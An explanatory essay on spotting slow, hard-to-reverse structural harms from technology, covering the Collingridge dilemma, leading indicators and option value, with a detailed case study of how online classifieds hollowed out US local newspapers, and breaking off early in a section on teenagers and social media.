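# Detecting delayed structural harms from technology before they become irreversible

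## Why slow harms are noticed late

A delayed structural harm is damage to an institution or social system that builds up through many ordinary uses of a technology and becomes visible years after its cause. American local newspapers lost advertising to websites well before most of the closures. Factories in particular towns lost jobs to Chinese imports while national averages looked healthy. Researchers still dispute whether social media has harmed teenagers in a similarly slow way. In all these cases, people bought and used things for sensible reasons, and hardly any single purchase did noticeable damage. The practical question, which now applies to artificial intelligence (AI) as well, is whether anyone can foresee such damage in time to prevent it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that over 100 experts from more than 30 countries helped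 to shape, classes effects on labor markets and human autonomy as "systemic risks", separate from malicious use and malfunctions.

### Accident, misuse and structure

People who worry about a technology tend to think of accidents, in which a machine does something its makers did not intend, or misuse, in which someone uses it to do harm. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argue that both views consider only the last step of a causal chain, and so lead to remedies aimed at that step, such as more careful engineering or punishing the culprit. Often, though, the level of risk would stay about the same whatever one engineer or one culprit did. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

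One historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize fast and completely or not at all. According to one prominent interpretation, this helped start the war and widen it, though historians still argue about how much the railways mattered. The trains ran as their designers intended and nobody misused them, so the case fits neither of the usual categories of harm, accident and misuse.

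*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for avoiding severe harm from very capable AI, defines structural harms more precisely. They arise among several people, organizations or AI systems, and changing one person's behavior, one system's alignment (roughly, whether it acts as its developer intends) or one system's safety controls would not have prevented them. The plan excludes these harms because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions, which a developer is badly placed to supply. This division of labor is reasonable, but it means a company can watch its own product closely and have no reason to look for structural harms.

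Structural harms can be hard to distinguish from accidents. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision system. As Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount, the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive car would look bad beside competitors', and the chief executive was reportedly considering cutting the unit. The apparent accident therefore had structural causes, and Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, notes that some researchers regard most AI risks as structural for similar reasons. A label that covers nearly every risk does little to distinguish among them. It is most useful for harms that fixing any single fault would have done little to prevent.

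Structural harms can appear quickly, as they did within days with the railway timetables. Slow harms are not always structural either. A drug's side effect may take twenty years to appear, but withdrawing the drug stops new cases. The trouble comes when a harm is both slow and structural. Edward Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes the usual pattern, in which people anticipate an innovation's benefits, which are concrete, immediate and private, while its harms tend to be unanticipated, diffuse, delayed and collective. The buyer of a new service knows what it saved him, but no one is told their share of the harm.

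Public institutions usually act only after a harm is visible. Andrews, in *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, points out that a lawsuit typically requires evidence of harm, and that an issue usually needs headlines and organized advocates before a legislature takes it up. He grants that institutions that wait for evidence waste less on trivial worries. He also distinguishes unintended consequences from unanticipated ones. A doctor who prescribes a painkiller and warns the patient not to drive expects drowsiness without intending it. A society can therefore respond late either because nobody foresaw the harm or because somebody did and no action followed.

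### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, gave the standard account of the timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's bad effects, people must know about them and be able to change the technology. Collingridge thought that these two conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, change is easy, but too little is known to justify it. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

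Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed its design and use, but could not have foreseen air pollution or the problem of lead in gasoline. Decades later the effects were plain, but the car was nearly impossible to change because other technologies had come to depend on it. Parson adds a political mechanism, in which a technology gains constituencies with an interest in keeping it as it is. Bengio and colleagues restate the problem for AI as an "evidence dilemma". If policymakers act too early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed.

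Collingridge's answer to the dilemma was to stop trying to predict and to keep technologies correctable, or "corrigible". Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, reports that Collingridge defined a decision as easy to correct when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and when the mistake imposes only small costs that they can remove quickly. Collingridge used studies of nuclear power, high-rise building, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle to identify signs that a technology is hard to correct: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialized infrastructure.

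Croy doubts that keeping technologies correctable removes the need for prediction. Correctability costs money, and how much a developer should spend on it depends on how likely and how serious the mistakes will be. Nobody in 1908 could have estimated what it would cost to monitor exhaust fumes, because nobody knew they needed monitoring. Croy argues that we usually have partial knowledge of a technology's effects, and that a sensible society keeps some correctable options among those it is developing without insisting that all of them be correctable.

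Another problem is that Collingridge's marks of inflexibility describe big hardware. A social media feed looks very easy to correct by his list, because it has small units and short lead times, and its owner can rewrite it overnight. But the changes around it become hard to reverse as people form habits, businesses come to depend on the feed, and whatever people used before disappears.

Parson finds that industrial democracies have controlled many technological risks rather well, which is more encouraging than the dilemma alone would suggest. They succeeded where a new technology caused harm through a familiar mechanism, such as a known pollutant, whose chemistry is the same whichever machine emits it. They also succeeded in civil aviation and nuclear power, where nobody could calculate the risks exactly but a few competent organizations ran the equipment and built in precautions. Control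 was harder where scientists had only just identified the mechanism of harm, as with the damage that chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer. Parson also finds control hard where the harm depends on how people and institutions respond to the technology, as with smartphones and social media, and where the technology itself is diffuse and ill-defined, as with AI. Delayed structural harms mostly fall into these harder categories, so past success with known pollutants and aircraft is only weak reassurance.

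### Leading and lagging indicators

How late people notice a harm depends partly on what they count. A lagging indicator, such as the number of newspapers still in print, changes only once the harm is well advanced, while a leading indicator changes before the harm is visible. Lagging indicators often measure a stock, which is the number of people or things in a system. Leading indicators often measure flows, the rates at which those people or things enter and leave.

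In a hypothetical occupation with 100,000 members, 5 percent leave each year and 5,000 beginners join, so the total holds steady. Then a new technology permanently cuts the intake to 3,000 a year. The intake has fallen by 40 percent at once, but the total falls by only 2 percent in the first year, to 98,000, and is still about 91,000 after five years. If nothing else changes, the total will eventually settle at 60,000, also a fall of 40 percent, but it will take about fourteen years to get halfway there. Someone who watches only the total will see a gentle decline for a long time and may well attribute it to something else.

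Flows can also mislead, because they fluctuate from year to year. A recession might cut the intake to 3,000 for two years and then pass. The stock would dip by less than 4 percent, and anyone who had announced the end of the occupation based on those two years would have raised a false alarm, which is a warning of a harm that does not come or is far smaller than warned. Waiting for the total to confirm the trend risks a miss, which is a harm that arrives without a warning that anyone heeded. More data reduces both errors, but yearly figures take years to accumulate.

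### What cannot be undone

Noticing damage late matters more when the damage remains after people remove its cause, as much of it does. This failure of a system to return to its earlier state is called hysteresis, a term from physics, where a piece of iron can stay magnetized after the magnetic field around it is switched off. A town that loses its factories to imports may stay poor even if the imports stop, because the firms and many of the skilled workers have gone elsewhere.

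Hysteresis covers both changes that are expensive to undo and changes that no amount of money can undo, and the two call for different treatment. If a town loses its newspaper, a wealthy donor can found a new one that may in time do the same job. But nobody can go back and report on the council meetings that no journalist attended, or give a sixteen-year-old another adolescence. Real cases mix the two. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a primary forest cleared for farming. A secondary forest may grow back and look much the same, but with different ecological features.

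If a harm can be repaired, the loss is at most the cost of repair plus whatever people suffer in the meantime, but an irreparable harm has no such limit. Parson calls it a success when regulation lags behind a technology and then catches up, but only if the environment is resilient enough not to collapse suddenly or change irreversibly before the controls arrive.

### When to act on a warning

Warnings arrive before proof, so someone has to decide how much probability is enough. A simple rule compares two mistakes. Let C be the cost of acting when the harm was never going to come. Let L be the cost of failing to act when the harm is real, counted as the extra loss compared with having acted. If the probability of harm is p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × L. Acting is the cheaper course when

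p > C / (C + L).

With C = 1 and L = 9, the threshold is 1/10, or 10 percent, where acting and doing nothing both have an expected loss of 0.9. At a probability of 20 percent, the expected loss is 0.8 from acting and 1.8 from doing nothing. If an official receives ten separate warnings of harms that each have a probability just over 10 percent, she is right to act on all ten, even though about nine of the harms will not happen.

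The rule assumes that action fully prevents the harm. Suppose the harm would cost 10 and acting costs 1, so L is 9. If acting prevents only half the harm, it saves 5 when the harm is real, for a net gain of 4. The threshold becomes 1/(1 + 4), or 20 percent. Now suppose the official waits some years while the technology becomes established, and an action that still prevents only half the harm costs 3. The net gain falls to 2 and the threshold rises to 3/(3 + 2), or 60 percent. This example illustrates the Collingridge dilemma. Evidence accumulates over time, but the amount needed to justify acting also grows, and if the threshold rises faster than the probability of harm, the official never has enough evidence to justify acting.

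The inputs to the rule above are unreliable. C and L usually fall on different people, who will dispute them, and for a new kind of harm p is close to a guess. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Seth Lazar lists predictions that went wrong because forecasters reasoned from a technology's properties to its social effects without considering the society itself, such as the predictions that online echo chambers were unavoidable and that AI-written text would by itself destroy democratic institutions. Lazar still thinks anticipation is especially worthwhile when progress is rapid, little time may pass between discovery and wide use, the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and people can influence them. That last condition is important to the rule, because an action that can't influence the outcome prevents no loss, so no probability is high enough to justify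 it.

Checking the guesses against past warnings is difficult. Lazar gives the example of machine-learning systems that discriminate against minorities. The damage so far has been smaller than the research literature suggested it might be, and he credits the researchers, who exposed the bias early and pressed for remedies. If he is right, their warnings worked but now look exaggerated. However, anyone whose prediction failed could claim that their warning prevented the harm, so the claim needs evidence of what people changed because of the warning.

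### The value of waiting

The C/(C + L) rule treats the decision as now or never, but it is often possible to wait and learn more. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and independent work by the French economist Claude Henry showed that the option to wait changes the calculation when one of the available steps is irreversible.

The OECD explains the idea with a forest that its owner can preserve or clear for farming, over two periods. The following numbers are invented. Farming is certain to yield 50 in each period. The standing forest yields 30 in the first period. In the second, it is equally likely to be worth 100, for example because it holds a valuable plant, or only 10. Clearing is permanent, and by the second period the owner knows which of the two values is correct.

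| Choice | First period | Second period, valuable forest | Second period, ordinary forest | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear now | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Preserve for good | 30 | 100 | 10 | 85 |
| Wait, then choose | 30 | 100 (keep) | 50 (clear) | 105 |

In a standard comparison, clearing is worth 100 and preserving is worth 85. Waiting is worth 105, which is 5 more than clearing immediately. Economists call this gain quasi-option value, the value of what one learns by putting off an irreversible step.

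The gain from waiting depends on both learning and irreversibility. If the owner had learned nothing by the second period, she would have to choose blind, and waiting would be worth only 85. If she could restore a cleared forest at no cost, she should clear at once, farm for one period, and restore the forest if it proved valuable, for an expected 125. If restoration costs money, she should still clear now when it costs less than 40, but wait when it costs more. A step that is expensive enough to undo can therefore justify the same caution as one that is impossible to undo.

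*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) discusses the link between this result and later work by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck on business investment, where a firm may gain by waiting to build a plant it could not resell. People seem to grasp the principle. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) reports a laboratory experiment that strongly supported Henry's prediction that someone who expects better information later will take a less irreversible position today.

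How much the value of waiting to learn more matters in practice is less certain, and the OECD found few estimates. A study of Costa Rican forests concluded that uncertainty justified more conservation, but ordinary questions of valuation mattered considerably more. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the chance to wait a year and learn more accounted for over 75 percent of what respondents would pay on average. In that case, the value of waiting counted against the clean-up, because money spent on it is hard to get back.

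The argument for waiting can therefore support either regulating or holding off. The OECD notes that in climate policy both acting and waiting have irreversible effects, because money spent on cutting emissions cannot be recovered and warming that happens while governments wait cannot be undone. With a new technology, the choice may be between delaying its release and delaying its regulation. Each side in such disputes tends to mention only what is irreversible about the other's proposal. The value of waiting favors delaying whichever step is harder to reverse. It favors delaying the release if the technology would create permanent dependence and the regulation could lapse after three years, and delaying the regulation if the product is easy to withdraw and the law would gain defenders and last for decades.

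The forest example makes delay look more informative than it usually is for technology, because the owner can learn what the forest is worth while leaving it alone. The social effects of a technology mostly become known through use, as Collingridge argued. A government that bans a product may therefore know little more in five years than it does today, and the same may be true of one that permits it everywhere without measuring its effects. A limited release in some towns or schools, with others left out for comparison, produces information while the damage is still small enough to repair. It works least well for harms that appear only once nearly everyone has adopted the technology, since a trial in a few towns can't reproduce that condition.

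## Local newspapers: advertising and staff went before the papers closed

Craigslist opened in some US cities years before it reached others, which created an unplanned trial of free online advertising. Economists have used the differences in timing to estimate its effect on local newspapers. The industry also published yearly figures on advertising, staff and circulation throughout its decline. Classified advertising fell from 2000 onward and newsroom staff fell steeply after 2006, while the number of titles fell more slowly than either.

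### How small ads paid for reporters

In 2000, classified ads (short notices offering things like jobs, cars, apartments and used furniture) brought US newspapers $19.6 billion, or 40 percent of their print advertising revenue, according to *Newspapers*, a chapter of a 2011 Federal Communications Commission study of American media. Readers paid about $11 billion for the papers themselves that year, according to *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers* (Djourelova, Durante and Martin, 2021), so classifieds made up roughly a third of newspapers' total revenue.

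Job ads don't depend on reporting, but local newspapers carried both because printing presses and delivery vans were expensive, and whoever owned them in a town could sell space to people who were hiring or selling a car. The profit from those ads paid for reporting that few readers would have bought separately, such as coverage of school board meetings. This cross-subsidy lasted only as long as advertisers had no cheaper way to reach the same people.

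Around 2010 the *Kansas City Star* charged $22.95 for a garage-sale ad, at least $79 for an apartment listing and at least $419 for a job listing. Craigslist charged nothing for any of them. Job ads also moved to Monster and CareerBuilder, car ads to AutoTrader, and house ads to Zillow. By 2010 newspapers' classified revenue had fallen 71 percent, to $5.6 billion. They lost 91 percent of their revenue from job ads, 78 percent from car ads and 60 percent from real estate. But revenue from everything else, including the garage sales and sofas that people associate with Craigslist, fell by only about 6 percent.

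Monthly visitors to newspaper websites rose from 43 million in early 2005 to 69 million in 2010. But online advertising revenue grew by about $1 billion in that period while print advertising revenue fell by $24.6 billion, so papers gained about four cents online for each dollar they lost in print.

### Warnings from inside the industry

Some of the earliest warnings came from people who ran or owned newspapers. In 1990 Robert Ingle, executive editor of the *San Jose Mercury News*, wrote a memo urging Knight Ridder, the chain that owned the paper, to build an online service around it. Knight Ridder had already invested too early in electronic news. Its Viewtron service, which delivered news to home terminals in the 1980s, had closed after losing about $50 million. The company still backed Ingle, and his service, Mercury Center, opened on America Online in 1993.

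Warren Buffett, whose company Berkshire Hathaway owned the *Buffalo News*, came to the problem through valuation. In his shareholder letter for 1991 he argued that newspapers were ceasing to be franchises, meaning businesses that can raise prices freely because customers see no close substitute. Readers and advertisers had more choices, so papers were becoming ordinary businesses. His arithmetic used a standard formula. If a firm earns E this year, its earnings grow forever at a rate g without new capital, and investors require a return of r, the firm is worth

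E / (r − g).

At a discount rate r of 10 percent, a paper with a yearly profit of $1 million that grows 6 percent a year is worth $25 million. If the profit stops growing, the paper is worth $10 million. It has lost 60 percent of its value, but this year's profit is still $1 million, so an owner who looks only at profit can't see the loss.

In 1992 Robert Kaiser, managing editor of the *Washington Post*, returned from a conference on digital media in Japan and wrote a memo to the paper's leadership. He proposed that the *Post* design an electronic newspaper and start developing electronic classifieds, largely as a defense. The company set up a digital subsidiary the following year.

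Philip Meyer, a journalism professor, published *The Vanishing Newspaper* in 2004. People mostly remember the book for extending a straight line through survey figures on daily readership until it reached zero in 2043. Meyer's main argument was that a paper's reporting earned it the trust of its town, that advertisers were paying for the resulting influence, and that owners who cut reporting to protect their profits were using up the influence they sold.

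All four were right about the direction, and two of the companies acted, so the case is not a clear example of a missed warning. But acting could not bring back the old income when a rival was giving the same product away. The Norwegian publisher Schibsted came closest to what Kaiser had in mind. It launched a classifieds site, Finn.no, in 2000, which came to dominate its market and made a large profit. Yet in 2024 Schibsted sold its newspapers to its largest shareholder, a trust, and kept the marketplaces. A publisher that moved early could keep its classified revenue, but once the ads could run without the newspaper, it had little commercial reason to keep spending that revenue on reporters. Ingle, Buffett and Kaiser were mainly concerned with newspapers as businesses, and solving that problem did not necessarily prevent the loss to towns.

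Buffett's later dealings show how hard it is to act on even a correct forecast. In 2011 and 2012 Berkshire bought 28 daily papers, along with many weeklies, for $344 million. He reasoned that papers in close-knit towns still had no real rival for local news, and the prices were low enough to allow for falling profits. In 2019 he told an interviewer that most newspapers were "toast", apart from a few national titles, and in 2020 Berkshire sold its papers, including the *Buffalo News*, for $140 million. It had collected profits in the meantime, so the loss was smaller than those prices suggest. He had seen the problem two decades before he bought the papers, but still misjudged how fast it would get worse.

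### Why high profits hid the decline

Newspapers were among the most profitable businesses in the country even as their position weakened. *Newspapers* reports that cash-flow margins averaged 29 percent in the late 1990s, after years of falling circulation. The margin at the newspaper division of Gannett, a large chain, rose from 27 percent in 1988 to 34 percent in 2000.

Much of this came from monopoly. In 1920, 42.6 percent of American cities with a daily paper had at least two competing ones, and by 2000 only 1.4 percent did. The surviving papers raised their advertising rates by 253 percent between 1975 and 1990, while consumer prices rose 141 percent. A paper could lose readers and still earn more from each ad. High ad prices also gave competitors more reason to enter the market, though that did not matter much until they could reach a whole town without a printing press.

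Cutting costs had a similar effect on the accounts. Suppose a paper takes in $100 million and spends $75 million, for a margin of 25 percent. If revenue then falls by 5 percent and the owner cuts spending to $68 million, the margin rises to just over 28 percent, even though the paper has fewer customers and probably fewer reporters.

Something similar happened at the *Des Moines Register*, which Gannett owned. Geneva Overholser, its former editor, recalled that the paper's plan for 1995 called for a profit margin of 23.4 percent, up from about 21 percent, while newsprint prices were soaring. The newsroom gave up another $63,000. She soon learned that Gannett's quarterly earnings had risen 22 percent during the negotiations. John Carroll, who edited the *Baltimore Sun* in the 1990s, remembered hearing "harvest strategy" at a board meeting there, and took it to mean extracting cash from a declining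 business until it died. He knew of no formal decision to do so. But if some owners did believe the decline was unavoidable, harvesting was a reasonable choice for their shareholders, and the high profits resulted from the decline even as they hid it.

Total revenue was equally reassuring in 2005, when newspapers earned $49.4 billion from print and online advertising, slightly more than they had earned from print alone in 2000. Classified revenue had slipped from $19.6 billion to $17.3 billion over the same period, and it fell by two-thirds in the next five years. In 2005, however, a sensible analyst could have attributed the earlier drop to the recession that followed the dot-com boom, because 2000 had been an exceptional year for job ads.

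Some observers were still optimistic well after that. In 2007 Joe Mahon, writing for a magazine of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, reported that small-market papers were prospering, and pointed to Lee Enterprises, a chain whose operating profit had averaged 20 percent over five years. He added that cable television and the web might eventually hurt small-town papers too. When newspaper shares rose 22 percent in the last quarter of 2010, the analyst Douglas Arthur expected advertising to grow in 2011 and was hopeful about the iPad. Small papers have since accounted for most closures, and Lee was among the chains that made severe layoffs in the late summer of 2026.

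### What Craigslist did to newsrooms

The fall in classified revenue coincided with fast internet connections, a deep recession and changing habits, so national figures can't isolate the effect of any one of them. Craigslist is useful here because it reached different places at different times. It opened in San Francisco in 1995, stayed in the Bay Area until 2000, and reached 115 places by 2005 and 331 by 2008. Djourelova and colleagues took the staff lists of more than 1,500 daily papers from trade yearbooks for 1995 to 2010. They compared papers before and after a local Craigslist site opened, using papers without one as the benchmark.

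They then added a second comparison. If lost advertising was doing the damage, papers that depended on classifieds should have suffered more. Nobody publishes that dependence paper by paper, so the economists checked which papers employed a classified-ads manager in 2000. Leaving out the controls, their equation is

outcome = β × (Craigslist has arrived) + γ × (Craigslist has arrived and the paper had a classifieds manager).

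Here β is the effect on papers without such a manager, and γ is the additional effect on papers with one. For the number of jobs, β was close to zero and γ was about −3. Papers had an average of 21 listed jobs, which gives the reported 14 percent reduction for papers that relied on classifieds. Across all papers, the average loss was about 1.2 jobs, or 6 percent. The yearbooks mostly list managers and editors, so these figures cover few ordinary reporters.

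There are good reasons to think this was cause and effect. Craigslist arrived earlier in larger places with better internet service, but after the economists adjusted for both, the timing of its arrival was unrelated to the size or circulation of the local papers. Before Craigslist arrived, staff numbers at the affected papers were not diverging from those at other papers. Craigslist also carried no news, so it could take a paper's advertisers without offering readers a substitute for the paper's reporting.

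After Craigslist arrived, newspapers that relied on classified ads cut editors who covered politics but kept their sports and entertainment editors. Mentions of local members of Congress and candidates fell by about 30 percent at these papers relative to others. Mentions of national party leaders did not change significantly, probably because papers can take national news from wire services. Circulation per person fell by about 4 percent. Craigslist had no significant effect on the number of papers in a county, and the papers printed as many pages as before.

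Turnout didn't change, but people became less likely to split their votes between parties, and ideologically extreme candidates did better. This fits the idea that voters who know little about a local candidate rely on the party label. An official who monitored only turnout, the obvious measure of civic damage, would have missed these changes.

These figures come from the 2021 version of the study. Djourelova, Durante and Martin published a later version in *The Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, which reports the same chain of effects, from lost staff to less political coverage, fewer readers and more partisan voting. Its summary refers to staff cuts at papers that relied on classifieds, while the 2021 summary referred to local papers in general. The size of the fall in coverage may also have changed. In *The Surprising Link Between Craigslist, Classified Ads, and Political Polarization*,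 an article for Stanford's business school, Butts (2025) gives an average fall of 12 percent in mentions of candidates in local congressional races. An average over all papers should be smaller than the effect on the most exposed ones, so 12 and 30 percent could both be right, but 12 percent is the safer figure for newspapers as a whole.

The finding that Craigslist closed no papers covers only dailies, though most American papers are weeklies, and the data stop in 2010, only a few years after Craigslist reached most of its locations. A paper that lost a seventh of its senior staff in 2007 might have closed in 2019 partly for that reason, and the study could not have detected it.

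### Counting papers and counting journalists

The most widely quoted figures on local news come from the Medill Local News Initiative at Northwestern University, whose researchers check papers individually and include only those that cover public business such as school board meetings. *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026) counts about 5,400 newspapers, down 40 percent from nearly 9,000 in 2004. It records 170 closures between July 2025 and August 2026, and 238 news deserts, which are counties with no locally based source of news. The number of news deserts rose by 26 from a year earlier, the largest annual rise in at least five years.

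Papers closed only slightly faster in the latest period, despite the sudden rise in news deserts. The 170 closures took place over fourteen months, or about 2.8 a week, compared with 136 in a year, or 2.6 a week, in the 2025 report. Yet news deserts had increased by only seven the year before, from 206 to 213, according to PRSA's *As Newspapers Close, News Deserts Expand, Report Finds* (2025). A closure creates a news desert only when it removes a county's last source, and by 2025, 1,524 counties had just one left. After two decades of closures, each new one is more likely to leave a county with none. Chance and individual decisions also affect the count. Illinois lost 30 papers in the latest period, and a single company, Paddock Publications, closed more than a dozen of them in one month.

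The Medill Local News Initiative's *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026) mentions 287 news startups that its researchers identified between 2022 and 2026. Most serve metropolitan areas, so they do little for a rural county that has lost its only weekly.

Counting newspapers misses staff cuts at papers that stay open, because a paper with three reporters counts the same as one with three hundred. The Raleigh *News & Observer* had 250 newsroom employees in 2004 and 103 by February 2011, and it stopped covering Durham's courts and schools full time.

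The Local Journalist Index is an attempt to measure reporting more directly. Its compilers are Muck Rack, a platform that connects journalists with public relations people, and Rebuild Local News, a nonprofit coalition that campaigns for public policies to support local journalism. Rebuild Local News' *New Local Journalist Index Reveals 2026 Data on Local News Crisis* (2026) gives a national average of 7.8 "local journalist equivalents" per 100,000 people, compared with roughly 40 journalists in 2002, a fall of 81 percent. Woodard (2026) explains in *The regional geography of local news coverage and ghost newspapers* that the compilers found 90,000 journalists who had published something online in the first quarter of 2026, and used AI to help identify which of their 4.2 million articles covered local subjects.

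The two figures in this comparison come from different methods. Kennedy (2025), in *Taking a closer look at the numbers behind a major new study*, points out that the figure of 40 comes from an earlier, separate study. The 2025 index left out stories without a byline, print papers without websites, and television stories that never appeared online, and it counted a freelancer as a tenth of a journalist. An older head count is unlikely to have made the same deductions, so the comparison probably exaggerates the fall. Rebuild Local News itself advises care with year-to-year comparisons because the method changed again in 2026. The drop from 8.2 in 2025 to 7.8 in 2026 may therefore not reflect a real decline.

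Even if the 2026 index missed half of the journalists that the older method would have counted, the true figure would be 15.6 per 100,000, a fall of 61 percent. The number of papers per person has fallen by about half since 2004, partly because the population has grown by about a sixth. Reporting has probably shrunk more than the number of papers, though the exact figure of 81 percent is not very reliable.

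The index's more striking claim, that 77 percent of counties had no local education coverage in early 2026, has even weaker support. It is based on the 181,949 articles that the compilers could confidently tie to a place, about 4 percent of the total. That averages 58 articles per county over three months, fewer than one busy weekly can print in that time. The filter probably discards a good deal of real local news.

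Fortune (2025) puts daily circulation at just over 15 million, down from 55.8 million in 2000. The table below covers different periods, so it cannot show which quantity fell fastest, but it shows how much the apparent size of the damage depends on what people count.

| Quantity | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified revenue | $19.6 billion (2000) | $5.6 billion (2010) | −71% |
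| Newsroom jobs at daily papers | 55,000 (2006) | 41,600 (2010) | −24% |
| Daily circulation | 55.8 million (2000) | just over 15 million (2025) | about −73% |
| Local journalists per 100,000 people | about 40 (2002) | 7.8 (2026) | −81%, by different methods |
| Newspaper titles | nearly 9,000 (2004) | about 5,400 (2026) | −40% |
| Counties that are news deserts | 150 (2005) | 238 (2026) | from 5% to 8% of all counties |

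Someone following only the last row would have seen little more than gradual change for twenty years. The industry's trade association published the figures in the first row every year.

### Predicting the next news deserts

Medill's Spiegel Research Center built a statistical model that uses demographic, economic and news outlet data to find counties at risk of losing local news. Medill Local News Initiative's *The State of Local News 2025* (2025) uses the model to identify 250 counties at high risk of becoming news deserts over the next decade.

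The result is closer to a measure of a county's risk of losing its paper than a forecast of when that will happen, because county statistics don't include owners' plans. A poor, thinly populated county may resemble existing news deserts and still keep its weekly for twenty years because the owner enjoys running it. Another may lose its paper next month because the owner retires and nobody wants to buy it, which Medill names as a common reason for recent closures.

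Medill Local News Initiative's *Methodology* for 2025 explains how the researchers count papers and record closures, but it does not describe the model or report how accurate earlier lists of endangered counties were. There seems to be no public record of the lists' accuracy. It would be simple to check how many of the 26 additional news deserts were among the 250 counties on the 2025 list, which predates most of the 2026 closures.

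That number should be compared with what chance would produce among the 1,524 counties with one news source, since anyone could have guessed that the new news deserts would come from that group. If the 250 listed counties were all in it, chance alone would put about four of the 26 on the list. Drawing the 26 at random from all of the roughly 2,930 US counties (out of 3,143) that were not yet news deserts in 2025 would put only about two on the list, but that benchmark is too low because it includes counties with several outlets, which are very unlikely to lose them all in a year. If 13 of the 26 were on the list, the model would have done three times better than someone who knew only which counties were down to their last outlet, while five would be almost no improvement.

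One year of data can test whether the model picks the right counties, but it is weak evidence of how quickly they will become news deserts. If all 250 do so within ten years, the average will be 25 a year. The number of news deserts rose by 26 in the latest report, close to that average, but by only seven the year before.

### How far online platforms were to blame

Newspaper circulation was falling relative to the number of households long before online platforms existed, although many accounts call the decline platform-driven. *Newspapers* gives a daily circulation of 41 million in 1940, 62 million in 1970 and 56 million in 2000. The number of households tripled between 1940 and 2000, from about 35 million to 105 million. Americans therefore bought more than one daily paper per household in 1940, about one in 1970, and about one for every two households in 2000. Most of this decline happened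 before Craigslist expanded beyond San Francisco. Television was part of the reason. Early evening news, changing work schedules and the move to the suburbs ruined the afternoon paper.

Revenue held up until the internet arrived. Print advertising revenue then fell by about $26 billion between 2000 and 2010, and classifieds accounted for $14 billion of that. The rest came from retail and national advertisers, who cut their spending in the recession and moved some of it to cable television and the web. Craigslist probably accounted for only a modest part of the loss. In a 2014 study, Robert Seamans and Feng Zhu estimated that it saved classified advertisers about $5 billion from 2000 to 2007. Newsroom jobs at daily papers fell by 24 percent between 2006 and 2010, whereas Djourelova and colleagues found that Craigslist's arrival reduced staff by an average of 6 percent. The two figures use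 different measures of staff, but the gap is wide enough that other causes could explain much of the decline.

Debt made the fall in revenue more dangerous. Chains had borrowed heavily to buy one another, and when advertising fell, some could not make their loan payments even though their papers still made money. The *Philadelphia Inquirer* and the Minneapolis *Star Tribune* both went bankrupt while profitable. The *Inquirer*'s owners owed almost $400 million.

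The evidence against investment firms is more mixed. By 2010 lenders and private equity firms owned about 15 percent of daily papers. They had often acquired them in bankruptcy, so much of their ownership came after the collapse in revenue and can't have caused it. The Pew Research Center found in 2011 that their cuts were not necessarily deeper than those of established chains. Poynter (2025) reported that most of the papers that closed in the year to October 2025 belonged to smaller chains and independent owners. Large city papers may be different. Dick Tofel, a former Dow Jones executive who co-founded the investigative outlet ProPublica, told the Medill Local News Initiative that he expects those owned by financial firms to go out of business because of how the firms run them.

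Small papers now also face other pressures. Newsprint prices rose nearly 18 percent in the year before the 2026 report, and by April only one American producer was left. Traffic to local papers' websites has dropped 50 percent, according to Editor and Publisher's *Medill releases 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026).

Online platforms explain much of why advertising income disappeared when it did, and why papers that relied on classifieds cut more staff than others. They do not explain the long loss of readers and only partly explain why particular papers closed. If a government had responded early and found a way to protect newspaper classifieds in 2000, it would have preserved a large income for companies whose readership per household had already halved in thirty years, and whose owners had spent the previous decade cutting newsrooms to raise margins. Some of that money would have kept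 reporters employed, but without conditions on its use, much of it would probably have gone to shareholders and lenders.

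## Teenagers and social media: a warning still disputed after the verdicts

Economists could count newspapers' lost advertising in dollars and trace part of the loss to Craigslist, because the site reached different places at different times. The suspected harm to teenagers is to how they feel, and most of the evidence comes from questionnaires. Doctors issued a warning within a few years of the first iPhone. Fifteen years later, two American juries have ruled against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and Australia has barred under-16s from holding social media accounts. Researchers still disagree about whether social media explains much of the rise in teenage distress.

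### What people could know, and when

In 2011 the American Academy of Pediatrics published a report by Gwenn O'Keeffe and Kathleen Clarke-Pearson on social media and children. It described "Facebook depression", in which young people who spend a lot of time on social media begin to show classic symptoms of depression. The evidence was thin, and critics soon complained that the report relied partly on news stories. Lauren Jelenchick and colleagues tested the idea in a 2013 study by messaging 190 university students at random moments to ask what they were doing online. They found no link between time on social networks and depression. A reader could reasonably have seen the warning as another panic like the earlier ones about comic books and television.

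The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, asks high-school students every two years whether they have felt so sad or hopeless for two weeks or more that they stopped some of their usual activities. From 1999 to 2011, between 34 and 37 percent of girls said yes. In 2013 the figure was 39 percent, the highest since the question was introduced. It reached 41 percent in 2017 and 57 percent in 2021, then fell to 53 percent in 2023. Among boys, it rose from 21 percent in 2011 to 28 percent in 2023. The 2013 figure for girls, published in 2014, was only two points above the earlier range, and the question could not show what caused the increase.

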